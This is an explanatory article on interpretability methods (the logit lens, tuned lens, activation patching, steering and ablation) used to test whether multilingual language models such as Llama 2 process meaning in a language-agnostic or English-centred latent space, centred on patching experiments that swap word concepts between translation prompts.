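# Editing hidden states to test whether language models use a language-agnostic latent space

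## The hypothesis of a shared space and why observation cannot settle it

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of parameters. Its training text is rarely divided equally among those languages. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, yet Llama 2 can work in all three. One explanation is that the model does much of its processing on meanings rather than words. On this view, French "fleur", English "flower" and Chinese "花" lead to the same internal code somewhere in the middle of the network, so the model can also use what it learned about flowers from English text when it works in French or Chinese. A language-agnostic space is a set of such codes that the model can use whatever the language of the text.

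The middle layers of a language model contain vectors of several thousand numbers rather than words, so researchers cannot directly check whether languages share a space there. They can measure the vectors and look for patterns, or change the vectors partway through a computation and observe the effect on the output. Much of the early evidence came from measurement, but the measurements disagree with one another, and more of them are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

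### From tokens to hidden states

The models at issue are decoder-only transformers, which read a text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Llama 2). The model looks up each token in a learned table and gets a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. This is the starting hidden state for that position, and each layer then adds something to it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the update for position *i* at layer *j* as

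$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

The function $f_j$ is the layer's computation. An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. Because the layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, information can survive many layers nearly unchanged. The sequence of hidden states through the layers is called the residual stream. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can edit a hidden state by replacing it with one from another text or adding a second vector to it, and the later layers will still run.

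After the last layer, *m*, the model multiplies the hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product $z_i = U h_i^{(m)}$ is a list of scores, one per token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, with the probability of token *t* proportional to $e^{z_{it}}$. Llama 2 has 32, 40 or 80 layers, depending on its size. The argument is about the intermediate layers, after the model has read in the tokens and before it has determined its output.

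### Three routes from French to Chinese

Suppose a prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with the translation left blank. A competent model fills in "花". At least three accounts could explain how the model gets from the French word to the Chinese one.

If the space is language-agnostic, the early layers turn "fleur" into the same code for the concept FLOWER (capitals mark a meaning, not a word) that German "Blume" would produce. The hidden state separately encodes that the answer should be in Chinese, and the late layers combine this with the concept to produce "花".

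An English-centred space is also shared, but its codes lie closest to those of English, or work best when they come from English. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the model literally translates through English, turning "fleur" into "flower" before producing the word in the output language. In the weak form, the middle layers hold concepts that are biased towards English because English dominated the training. The difference could matter in practice for French, which distinguishes "fleuve", a river that reaches the sea, from "rivière", one that joins another river. Translating through the word "river" would lose this distinction, while a concept biased towards English could keep it. Lisa Schut and colleagues, among others, have argued that models reason in English in their middle layers.

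Under the language-specific hypothesis, languages share no common code. Only the parts of the model that handle French, or French-to-Chinese translation, can use the representation of "fleur", and the model must learn separately to translate "Blume" into "花". *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared "semantic hub" and describes the rival hypothesis as a partition of the hidden-state space into disjoint subspaces, which the model processes separately.

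Both shared-space hypotheses fit a three-stage picture in which early layers combine word fragments into larger units, intermediate layers process the meaning, and late layers express the result in the right language. Wendler and colleagues call these stages input space, concept space and output space. The picture doesn't specify how strongly the middle stage is biased toward English. It also allows a mixture, since a vector with thousands of dimensions could represent meaning with a shared code in some directions and a language-specific code in others.

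### Translated sentences in the middle layers

A natural way to check for a shared space is to feed a model a sentence and its translation and compare the hidden states. Wu and colleagues did this in four models with 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity between translations rose above 0.8, but translations were clearly more similar than mismatched sentences only in the middle layers.

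Similarity between translations is hard to interpret without a comparison to mismatched sentences. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish. Similarity between translations jumped between layers 4 and 6 and stayed high until layer 22, as the three-stage picture predicts. But random English and Finnish sentences followed the same curve at a lower level, because the models squeezed all their hidden states into a narrow region, whatever the sentences meant. Subtracting the random baseline does not fully fix the measure, because even an untrained model showed a gap between translations and random pairs, possibly from names that look the same in both languages.

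Leino and Tiedemann therefore added a stronger test, projection weighted canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well two sets of vectors correlate after the best linear transformation of each. The trained models' scores peaked at about 0.7, far above those for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs. This is decent evidence that the two languages have matching structure in the middle layers. But because the test ignores linear transformations, it cannot distinguish one shared code from two codes that are rotated copies of each other. In the second case, a layer that can use the English code might get nothing useful from the Finnish one.

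Other measurements suggest that the hidden states remain language-specific. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran parallel Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences through Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model. If the middle of the network were language-neutral, a Portuguese sentence should lie no closer to the average Portuguese sentence than its Spanish translation does. But at layer 8, 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest to the average of their own language. A simple classifier could also use the hidden states at every layer to distinguish about 200 languages, with an average F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) between 0.88 and 0.91.

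This rules out a middle stage with no trace of the input language. It is much weaker evidence against shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. If the model added one fixed "Portuguese" vector to every Portuguese sentence and shared everything else with Spanish, the sentences would still cluster neatly by language.

Hidden states for two languages may also be similar merely because both runs are heading for the same correct answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave the same maths problems in 11 languages to models that write out their reasoning, and found that the hidden states for well-resourced languages such as German were the most similar to those for English. They then split the problems by whether the model got them right. German stayed close to English even when the model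 got the answer wrong, which is evidence against this explanation for German. For Thai the similarity was greater when the answer was correct, and Swahili was less similar to English in both cases.

Greater similarity between languages need not improve transfer, the benefit that first made a shared space desirable. Transfer here means how much training on one language improves predictions in another. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of a billion parameters, varying the tokenizer while holding the model design and data sources fixed. Tokenizers that gave each language a fairer share of the vocabulary made it much easier to match sentences with their translations in the early and middle layers. For English and German, 90% of sentences had their true translation as nearest neighbour by layer 10 instead of layer 13. Transfer hardly changed, with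 every tokenizer's effect within half a percentage point of the average. The fairer tokenizers did lead languages to share more of the neurons that store facts, so the extra similarity probably had some effect.

### Reading words out of the middle layers

Similarity scores cannot identify the language of a hidden state, but the logit lens might. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the logit lens can multiply an intermediate one by *U*, as if it were the final one, to find which words score highest.

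Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 2 in the study that started much of the current debate. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its translation directly from the lens. German, French and Russian versions of the list left out words that begin with the same token as their English counterparts. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or fill it in where it was missing from a sentence.

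In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart got noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, although neither the question nor the answer was in English, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, the lens output was close to uniform over the vocabulary up to layer 40, favoured English from layer 41 to 70, and switched to Chinese in the last ten layers. The pattern was less clear in the repetition task, where Chinese rose alongside English.

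Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2's internal common language is concepts, with a bias towards English, rather than English itself. They measured how strongly the hidden states align with the output vectors of the vocabulary, on a scale where 100% is those vectors' typical alignment with one another. During the English phase, the alignment was only about 20%. Most of the hidden state therefore pointed in directions that have little bearing on any immediate output word, and the lens cannot show what those directions represent. Their conclusion is the weak form of the English-centred hypothesis. It is consistent with the data, but the data do not prove it. Wu and colleagues later found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, passes through Chinese when it reads English, and that BLOOM, which was trained more evenly across languages, shows no clear intermediate language.

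The lens also has technical problems. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that it systematically favours some words over others, relative to the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family. In BLOOM, the top word was often the input token. These problems arise partly because a model can encode the same property differently at different depths, while *U* fits only the last layer.

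Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer ℓ:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the words read from layer ℓ match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting tuned lens is better than the raw lens for most purposes, but it is poorly suited to detecting a hidden English stage. If the final answer is Chinese, training rewards a correction that turns an English-looking state into the Chinese answer, so the tuned lens may erase signs of English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason, although the raw lens may exaggerate English.

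### One set of hidden states, three answers

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by applying both lenses to the same hidden states, along with a geometric probe that does not use output words. The probe fits a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) to each language's typical hidden states at each layer, then assigns each new hidden state to the cloud it most plausibly came from. The study covered up to 27 languages and up to 12 models, from GPT-2 and Llama 2 to the far more multilingual Apertus.

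On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the raw logit lens assigned the most probability to English, while the tuned lens and the geometric probe gave the most weight to the language of the question. The probe also showed the languages mixing earlier in the network than either lens suggested. The raw lens and the probe differed most on moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Between halfway and three-quarters of the way through these models' layers, the raw lens still showed a strong English presence, while the probe already indicated the question's language. For Apertus, the two methods' results were closer on average because both gave English little weight. But when Bayazit and colleagues followed Apertus and OLMo-2 through training, the probe and the raw lens seldom ranked the same language highest at any stage.

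The geometric probe also gave mixed results across models. It showed a temporary shift towards English in Aya-23, but in OLMo-2 the languages were well separated through nearly the whole network. The OLMo-2 result looks closer to the language-specific hypothesis than any other result in the study.

Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which probe is right, because there is no independent record of the model's "true" internal language to check against. The question may not be well posed, because the probes measure different things. The raw lens shows which words a hidden state is near, the tuned lens shows which words it will probably lead to, and the geometric probe shows which language's usual hidden states it resembles. One vector could be near "flower", lead to "花" and sit among the French hidden states at the same time. A claim that a model "works in English" should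 therefore specify which probe was used.

### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect probe shows only that a pattern is present in hidden states, not that the model relies on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, demonstrated this in a setting where they knew the right answer, by training tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. From the trained models, they could decode each position's nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, and which bracket had to close next. Removing the directions that encoded depth or distance made almost no difference. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on long-range pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.

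These were two-layer models, and other edits suggested that their attention step does use the depth and distance information, so a failed removal does not prove that the information is irrelevant. But the gap between what a probe can recover and what affects the output also appears in a pretrained language model. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe accurately recovered a variable from the hidden states of OLMo-2-1B, yet overwriting the entire hidden state failed to steer the output. Similarly, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features that best matched a probe for true and false statements were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

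The same doubt applies to the English words inside Llama 2. The late layers may build "花" from the part of the hidden state that the lens reads as "flower". Or the code for FLOWER may just happen to lie near the English output vector, while the late layers work from the large remainder that the lens does not register. Both explanations predict the same lens readings and similarity scores. Telling them apart requires changing the hidden state, for instance by swapping FLOWER for another concept between the layers, as Clément Dumas and colleagues later did, and checking whether the Chinese word changes with it.

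## How hidden states are edited and what each result would mean

Researchers need at least two runs to swap one concept for another inside a model. They run the model on one prompt and save a hidden state, then run it on a second prompt and replace a hidden state with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, so any change in the answer comes from the edit.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) edits hidden states during word translation. One prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then asks for the translation of "Buch" (BOOK), which should be "libro". Another lists five French words with their Chinese translations, then asks for the translation of "citron" (LEMON), which should be "柠檬". When a hidden state from the BOOK prompt replaces one in the LEMON prompt, the model could answer with BOOK or LEMON, in Italian or Chinese.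 Each of these four answers would imply something different about where the model represents language and meaning.

### Setting up an edit

Here, the donor run uses the BOOK prompt and the recipient run uses the LEMON prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs, because researchers also need the recipient prompt's output without the edit.

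Copying a hidden state can only provide information about properties that differ between the donor and recipient prompts, so the choice of donor determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the recipient prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor that begins "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, so copying from it locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. The donor "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language. The BOOK and LEMON prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, so the model's answer shows which of these the copy transferred.

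Some earlier experiments added random noise to the input instead of using a second real text. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because noise can break the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) copy a person's name into the answer. Their attention to the correct name was normally 0.58. With noise added, it fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the wrong name. Swapping one name for another left the heads working normally.

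Researchers must also choose which token position to edit. In a translation prompt, the two natural choices are the last token of the word to be translated, where the model probably stores the word's meaning, and the last token of the prompt, from which it predicts the answer. Editing only one position can miss a signal stored at another. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, edit only the last token of the prompt and warn that a failed edit there does not show that the model lacks the signal.

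### Four kinds of edit

Let $h$ be the recipient's hidden state at the chosen position and layer, and $h_D$ the donor's. Activation patching overwrites one with the other:

$$h \leftarrow h_D$$

Replacing a hidden state with the donor's tests whether the donor's state contains enough information to change the output in a particular way. It cannot identify which part of the state caused the change, because thousands of numbers are replaced at once.

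Steering adds a vector and keeps the rest of the recipient's state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is usually a difference between hidden states. For example, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) suggests subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" to make a text more loving. Steering tests whether that difference alone is enough to shift the output.

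The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and setting it too high ruins the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed a small Qwen model towards Chinese while it answered 200 school science questions in English. With a moderate push, the model reasoned in Chinese 98% of the time and gave a valid final answer to 87% of the questions. With a strong push, it always wrote in Chinese but never gave a valid answer. To compare edits fairly, Srivastav reports the length of the change divided by the length of the original hidden state.

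Ablation removes something. Let $B$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, so that $BB^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace they span. Then

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda BB^\top h$$

removes that part entirely when $\lambda = 1$ and shrinks it when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A negative $\lambda$ amplifies it. Ablation asks whether the behaviour depends on the removed part. Zero may be an unusual value for the model to encounter, so some researchers set the removed part to its average across many texts instead.

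The last kind of edit swaps only a subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h + BB^\top (h_D - h)$$

The recipient takes the donor's values along the chosen directions and keeps its own everywhere else. This swap tests whether those directions alone encode a property. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) use it to change grammatical properties such as singular and plural along a single learned direction. The swap is the same as overwriting if $B$ spans the whole space, and the same as full ablation if the donor's state is zero.

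### Four possible answers

Suppose that, at a single layer, the researchers replace the hidden state at the last token of the LEMON prompt with the one from the BOOK prompt.

| Answer | What the copied state supplied | What this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| "柠檬" (LEMON in Chinese) | Neither | The state does not yet hold the language or the concept, or later layers replace both from the rest of the prompt |
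| "limone" (LEMON in Italian) | Output language | The state holds the output language, while the concept still has to arrive from another position |
| "书" (BOOK in Chinese) | Concept | The later layers can express in Chinese a concept that came from a German-to-Italian run |
| "libro" (BOOK in Italian) | Both | The state holds both, possibly as a finished Italian word |

"Limone" and "书" are the informative answers, because each shows either the language or the meaning changing without the other. "Libro" fits every hypothesis. The model may also give an answer outside the table. English "book" would suggest that the edit disturbed the choice of language, and nonsense would suggest that it damaged the computation.

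If the researchers instead overwrite the state at "citron", the rest of the prompt still specifies Chinese as the output language. A model that stores BOOK in a shared code should now answer with the Chinese word for "book". But Dumas and colleagues point out that a model with language-specific codes might give the same answer, because the edit might copy over a German code for BOOK, which a separate German-to-Chinese circuit then translates. Such a model would need a circuit for every pair of input and output languages, or 90 circuits for ten languages, while a model with a shared code would need only one output circuit per language. The language-specific explanation is therefore more complicated, but this result doesn't rule it out.

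Dumas and colleagues therefore average the states from *k* donors that all translate BOOK, each between a different pair of languages:

$$h \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{D_i}$$

Suppose that each donor's state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $h_{D_i} = z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\ell_i}$. The average then contains $z_{\text{BOOK}}$ in full but only a blend of the language parts, so the model should still output "书". If each language instead has its own unrelated code, the average is a mixture that no circuit has learned to decode. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that if codes were language-specific, the edit could not change the concept while the output language stays fixed. This inference is reasonable for the averaged donors used in the paper, but too strong for a single donor.

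### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses agree about some edits, so no one experiment separates them all.

| Edit | Language-agnostic space | English-centred space | Language-specific representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy BOOK from a German-to-Italian prompt over "citron" | "书" | "书" | Usually not "书", unless a German-to-Chinese circuit can use the copy |
| Copy BOOK averaged over several language pairs | "书", about as often as with one donor or more | "书", but an English donor does at least as well | Failure |
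| Steer towards a topic with vectors from different languages | Similar effects from every language | Strongest effect from English vectors, whatever the output language | Strongest effect from vectors in the output language |
| Remove language-specific directions in the middle layers | Meaning and reasoning survive | Meaning and reasoning survive, and answers drift into English | Meaning and reasoning suffer |
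| Result that would count against the hypothesis | One language's donors or vectors reliably beat the others | Other languages do as well as English in a model trained mostly on English | Averaged or foreign donors do as well as donors in the same languages |

The steering row follows Schut and colleagues, who reason that vectors from different languages should work about equally well in a universal space. If English vectors worked better, the cause would still be unclear. The model may have learned English codes more precisely because it saw more English text, or it may have built the codes of other languages around the English ones.

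These edits also do little to separate the strong and weak forms of the English-centred hypothesis. Swapping the hidden states for "fleuve" and "rivière" might separate them better, because the swap should change nothing if the model has already turned both words into "river", but could change the answer otherwise.

### Enough to change an answer, and needed to produce it

An answer of "书" shows that the copied state is sufficient to bring BOOK into the Chinese output, but not that the model needs a shared code when it translates normally. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish sufficiency from necessity by the direction of the copy. Denoising copies a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not. If the behaviour appears, the copied state was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies a state in the opposite direction. If the behaviour disappears, the replaced state was necessary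 for it.

Restoring a component's output and breaking it can reveal different parts of the same mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the head's output doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already reflects both words. In a normal run, breaking either the head or the neuron stops the completion.

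Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two parts can do the job, restoring one is enough, but breaking one changes little. Some models have backup heads that become active only when researchers disable another head, and in one measurement the backup recovered about 70% of the lost effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, noising recovers every part of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Most methods for finding circuits automatically rely on noising, so they can miss redundant routes, for example if a model had both a shared route and a language-specific route for the same translation.

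The BOOK and LEMON patch mostly tests sufficiency. A rise in the probability of BOOK shows that the copied state can supply BOOK. The fall in the probability of LEMON is weaker evidence that the model needed the old state, because probabilities add up to one and the rise in BOOK could by itself have lowered LEMON.

Ablation, which removes part of a hidden state, is the usual way to test whether a model needs that part, but it has problems too. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed language-specific directions from the middle layers of ten models and strengthened them again in the upper layers. Average accuracy on maths problems in 11 languages rose by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas it should have fallen if reasoning needed those directions. In a separate test, one of the models answered in English more often as more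 of these directions were removed.

The models may still have reasoned with language-specific information that remained outside the removed subspace, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that they can reason without such information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) removed subspaces of the same kind from four models and trained a new classifier on what was left. The classifier still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

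A successful ablation can also be ambiguous. When Srivastav removed one language direction at the final layer of the small Qwen model, the proportion of Chinese characters in its output fell from 89% to 18%. He interprets this as a fallback to English rather than proof that the direction is strictly necessary for representing the language.

### Why researchers sweep through the layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer holds the information they want to move, so they repeat the same edit at each layer in turn. When they edit the last token of the prompt, they can predict the result before the first layer and after the final one. The BOOK and LEMON prompts both end in a quotation mark, so their vectors at that position are the same before the first layer, and copying the BOOK vector into the LEMON prompt leaves "柠檬" as the answer. After the final layer, the hidden state at that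 position fully determines the next token, so the same copy must produce "libro".

If the answer changes to "limone" (Italian for "lemon") before it becomes "libro" (Italian for "book"), the output language enters this position at an earlier layer than the concept, as Dumas and colleagues found in Llama 2. If it changes to "书" (Chinese for "book") first, the concept enters earlier. If it changes directly to "libro", either both enter together or the model does not represent them separately.

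A successful edit at layer 15 shows only that the information is available by that layer. An earlier layer may have computed it, because the copied state includes everything that the earlier layers added.

Researchers sometimes edit several layers at once. Dumas and colleagues overwrite "citron" at a starting layer and every layer after it, because the concept seems to build up in the last token over several layers. This makes the edit more powerful, but it also makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible for the effect. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching a group of adjacent layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. They recommend trying single layers first.

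### Controls

The simplest control is the unedited baseline. A patch that produces "书" half the time may be impressive if the model rarely translates BOOK into Chinese in an ordinary French-to-Chinese prompt, but would be poor if the model nearly always does. Körner and colleagues make this comparison for every pair of languages. They also use donors with the recipient's own language pair and donors that merely copy an English word. The English-copying donors are a useful check on the English-centred hypothesis.

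Copying states from an unrelated donor text tests whether the effect depends on the content of those states. Qian and Scherrer find texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copy states from the good run into the bad one. They repeat this with states from a run that translates a different text. If these states help as much as the original ones, the patch probably supplied a general signal, such as "write in English".

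Qian and Scherrer also use the average of all the successful donors' states, which retains what those runs have in common and blurs the content of each text. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and the edit might fail only because of that. They therefore scale the average up to the typical length of a single donor's state.

The standard control for steering is a random vector of the same length. When Srivastav steered the small Qwen model from English to Chinese at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random vector. Disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the switch.

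But a random direction is a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that matters. Punglia and colleagues add a stricter control, using the directions along which hidden states vary most, found without language labels. In a distilled DeepSeek model, ten of these directions captured 26.5% of the difference between translations at one middle layer, more than the 24.0% captured by the language subspace. Editing a language subspace may therefore affect a good deal besides language.

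### Scoring the answer

Most patching experiments measure only the effect on the next token. The obvious measure is the token's probability, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can distort the size of an effect. The softmax function is exponential, so raising a token's score by 2 can add one percentage point to its probability or 40, depending on its initial probability.

They generally prefer the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda put it on a common scale:

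$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{edited}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

$LD$ is the score of the donor's answer minus that of the recipient's. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the edited run scores the donor's answer above the recipient's by as much as the donor run did. For BOOK and LEMON, comparing "书" with "柠檬" isolates a change of concept, and comparing "书" with "libro" isolates a change of language. The measure can mislead because an edit that damages the model may lower the score of the recipient's answer without raising that of the donor's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores too.

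A first token may not identify a word. Körner and colleagues note that "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token, so the model may appear to have the right concept and then finish the wrong word. A concept may also have several correct translations that begin differently, so Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the translations they find in a multilingual dictionary. They also exclude cases where two of the answers they want to distinguish share a first token.

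Körner and colleagues instead let the model finish its answer and count it as correct only if the whole word matches. This avoids false credit for "organizer", but it marks valid synonyms wrong, so they also had native speakers check some outputs. Full-answer accuracy is also all-or-nothing, so it can miss an edit that moves the model most of the way towards a new answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory sweeps and consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a hypothesis.

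Longer answers require a separate check on the output language. One of the edits that Punglia and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on maths problems in 11 languages from 62.8% to 65.8%. But it lowered the proportion of answers in the language of the problem from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the proportion that were both correct and in the right language from 62.6% to 53.8%.

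## Patching a word's meaning from one translation prompt into another

Dumas and colleagues ran the BOOK and LEMON experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They paired 200 German-to-Italian donor prompts with French-to-Chinese recipient prompts, using 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts. In the text below, BOOK and LEMON stand for all of these pairs.

They patched the end of the prompt, then the word to be translated, and finally replaced the single donor with an average over several languages. The averaging test is their main evidence for a language-agnostic space. It is better evidence than any single patch, but it does not rule out one kind of language-specific code.

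### The output language arrives before the concept

The first patch overwrote the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. When any layer up to 11 was patched, the model still output LEMON in Chinese. Patching layers 12 to about 16 made it output LEMON in Italian, and patching later layers made it output BOOK in Italian. The last position therefore holds the output language by about layer 12 and the concept a few layers later. The concept seems to appear there gradually, over layers 16 to 20.

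The result for layers 0 to 11 could mean that the last position contains no information about the task yet, or that later layers undo the patch's effect. To check, Dumas and colleagues took states from prompts that kept the layout but paired random words in random languages, and so specified no output language. Copying these states at layers 0 to 11 did no harm either. At this depth the last position probably encodes little more than "the answer goes here". Donor prompts with "@" in place of the quotation marks worked almost as well at layers 5 to 11, though not earlier, so the encoding is fairly general. Shuffling the characters of the donor prompt made the correct answer very unlikely.

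A separate test supports the estimate of layer 16 for the concept. The last-token state is copied into a prompt of repeated words ("king king", "hello hello"), so that the model writes out whatever the state contains. BOOK became readable in Italian from layer 16.

Language and concept are less clearly separated in other models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, patching produced LEMON in Italian less often at any layer, which suggests that the computations of language and concept overlap more. Their order may also depend on the task, since Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall.

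### Changing the concept while keeping the language

Patching the last token's hidden state never produced BOOK in Chinese. By the time that state encodes the concept, it also encodes the output language, so copying the whole state transfers both.

Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the hidden states of "citron" with those of "Buch" from layer *j* onward. The model gave BOOK in Chinese with high probability for every starting layer from 0 to 15. For later starting layers, it gave LEMON in Chinese, because LEMON had already moved from "citron" to the end of the prompt. In both patching experiments, the concept moved from the word to the last position at about the same layer.

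This result is consistent with the model representing concept and language independently, but also with it entangling the two, since a German-to-Chinese circuit could have translated a German-specific representation of BOOK. A failed patch would have been evidence against both accounts.

Success at the earliest starting layers is also not very surprising, because overwriting a position at nearly every layer is close to replacing "citron" with "Buch" in the French prompt. The model then only has to translate a German word in a prompt whose examples translate from French.

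The ambiguity also affects newer work that uses the same patch for measurement. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models on English documents, each preceded by a one-sentence summary in another language. They then copied a word's hidden state from a prompt that repeats Japanese words into a prompt that translates Japanese into English. They counted a patch as successful only if the whole output word matched, which avoids the problems of first-token scoring. The patch worked only when the state came from an early layer, and success fell to near zero after about layer 14 for most models and directions.

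Averaged over starting layers 0 to 14, the model trained with attached summaries produced the donor's word in English in 58.8% of cases, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on the same summaries as separate documents. For English to Bengali, the rates were 15.4% and 1.3%.

Wang and colleagues interpret a higher rate as closer alignment of concepts between the two languages. But their donor and recipient prompts share an input language, so a model with a purely Japanese code for CAT and a good Japanese-to-English circuit would also score well. The rates show that attaching the summaries helped the model translate a Japanese word into English, but they are weak evidence that it did so through a shared code.

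### Averaging a concept over several languages

To test whether the codes are independent or entangled, Dumas and colleagues replaced the single donor with an average over several language pairs, again patching at the word to be translated from layer *j* onwards. Averaging should preserve BOOK if the codes are independent and lower the probability of "书" if they are entangled.

The experiment used five donor prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The recipient prompt still translated from French to Chinese. The probability of BOOK in Chinese rose above its level with the single German-to-Italian donor, although the paper shows the size of the rise only as a curve.

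Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. The model may map the word for BOOK onto the concept imperfectly in any one language, and averaging reduces errors that the languages don't share. Körner and colleagues later found that averaging moves ambiguous words towards the sense that most of the languages share, which may also contribute to the effect.

To test whether averaging helps simply by smoothing out the influence of the five worked examples in each prompt, the researchers averaged five German-to-Italian donors that all translated BOOK but had different examples. This did not raise the probability of BOOK in Chinese, so the gain seems to require donors from different language pairs.

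The gain from averaging across languages also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The gain is therefore unlikely to result from one model's particular size or training data.

### Three codes and what averaging does to them

In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, an earlier version of the study, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) draw entangled codes as a different arrow for BOOK in each language. They expect the average of these arrows to be harder for the model to interpret, but that depends on how the arrows differ.

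Any of the three toy codes in the table could produce the single-donor result. The four donors translate BOOK from German, Dutch, Spanish and Russian, and the numbers 2 and −2 stand for BOOK and LEMON.

| | Additive code | Multiplied code | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK in German | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| BOOK in Dutch | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, −1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| BOOK in Spanish | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
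| BOOK in Russian | (2, 0, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
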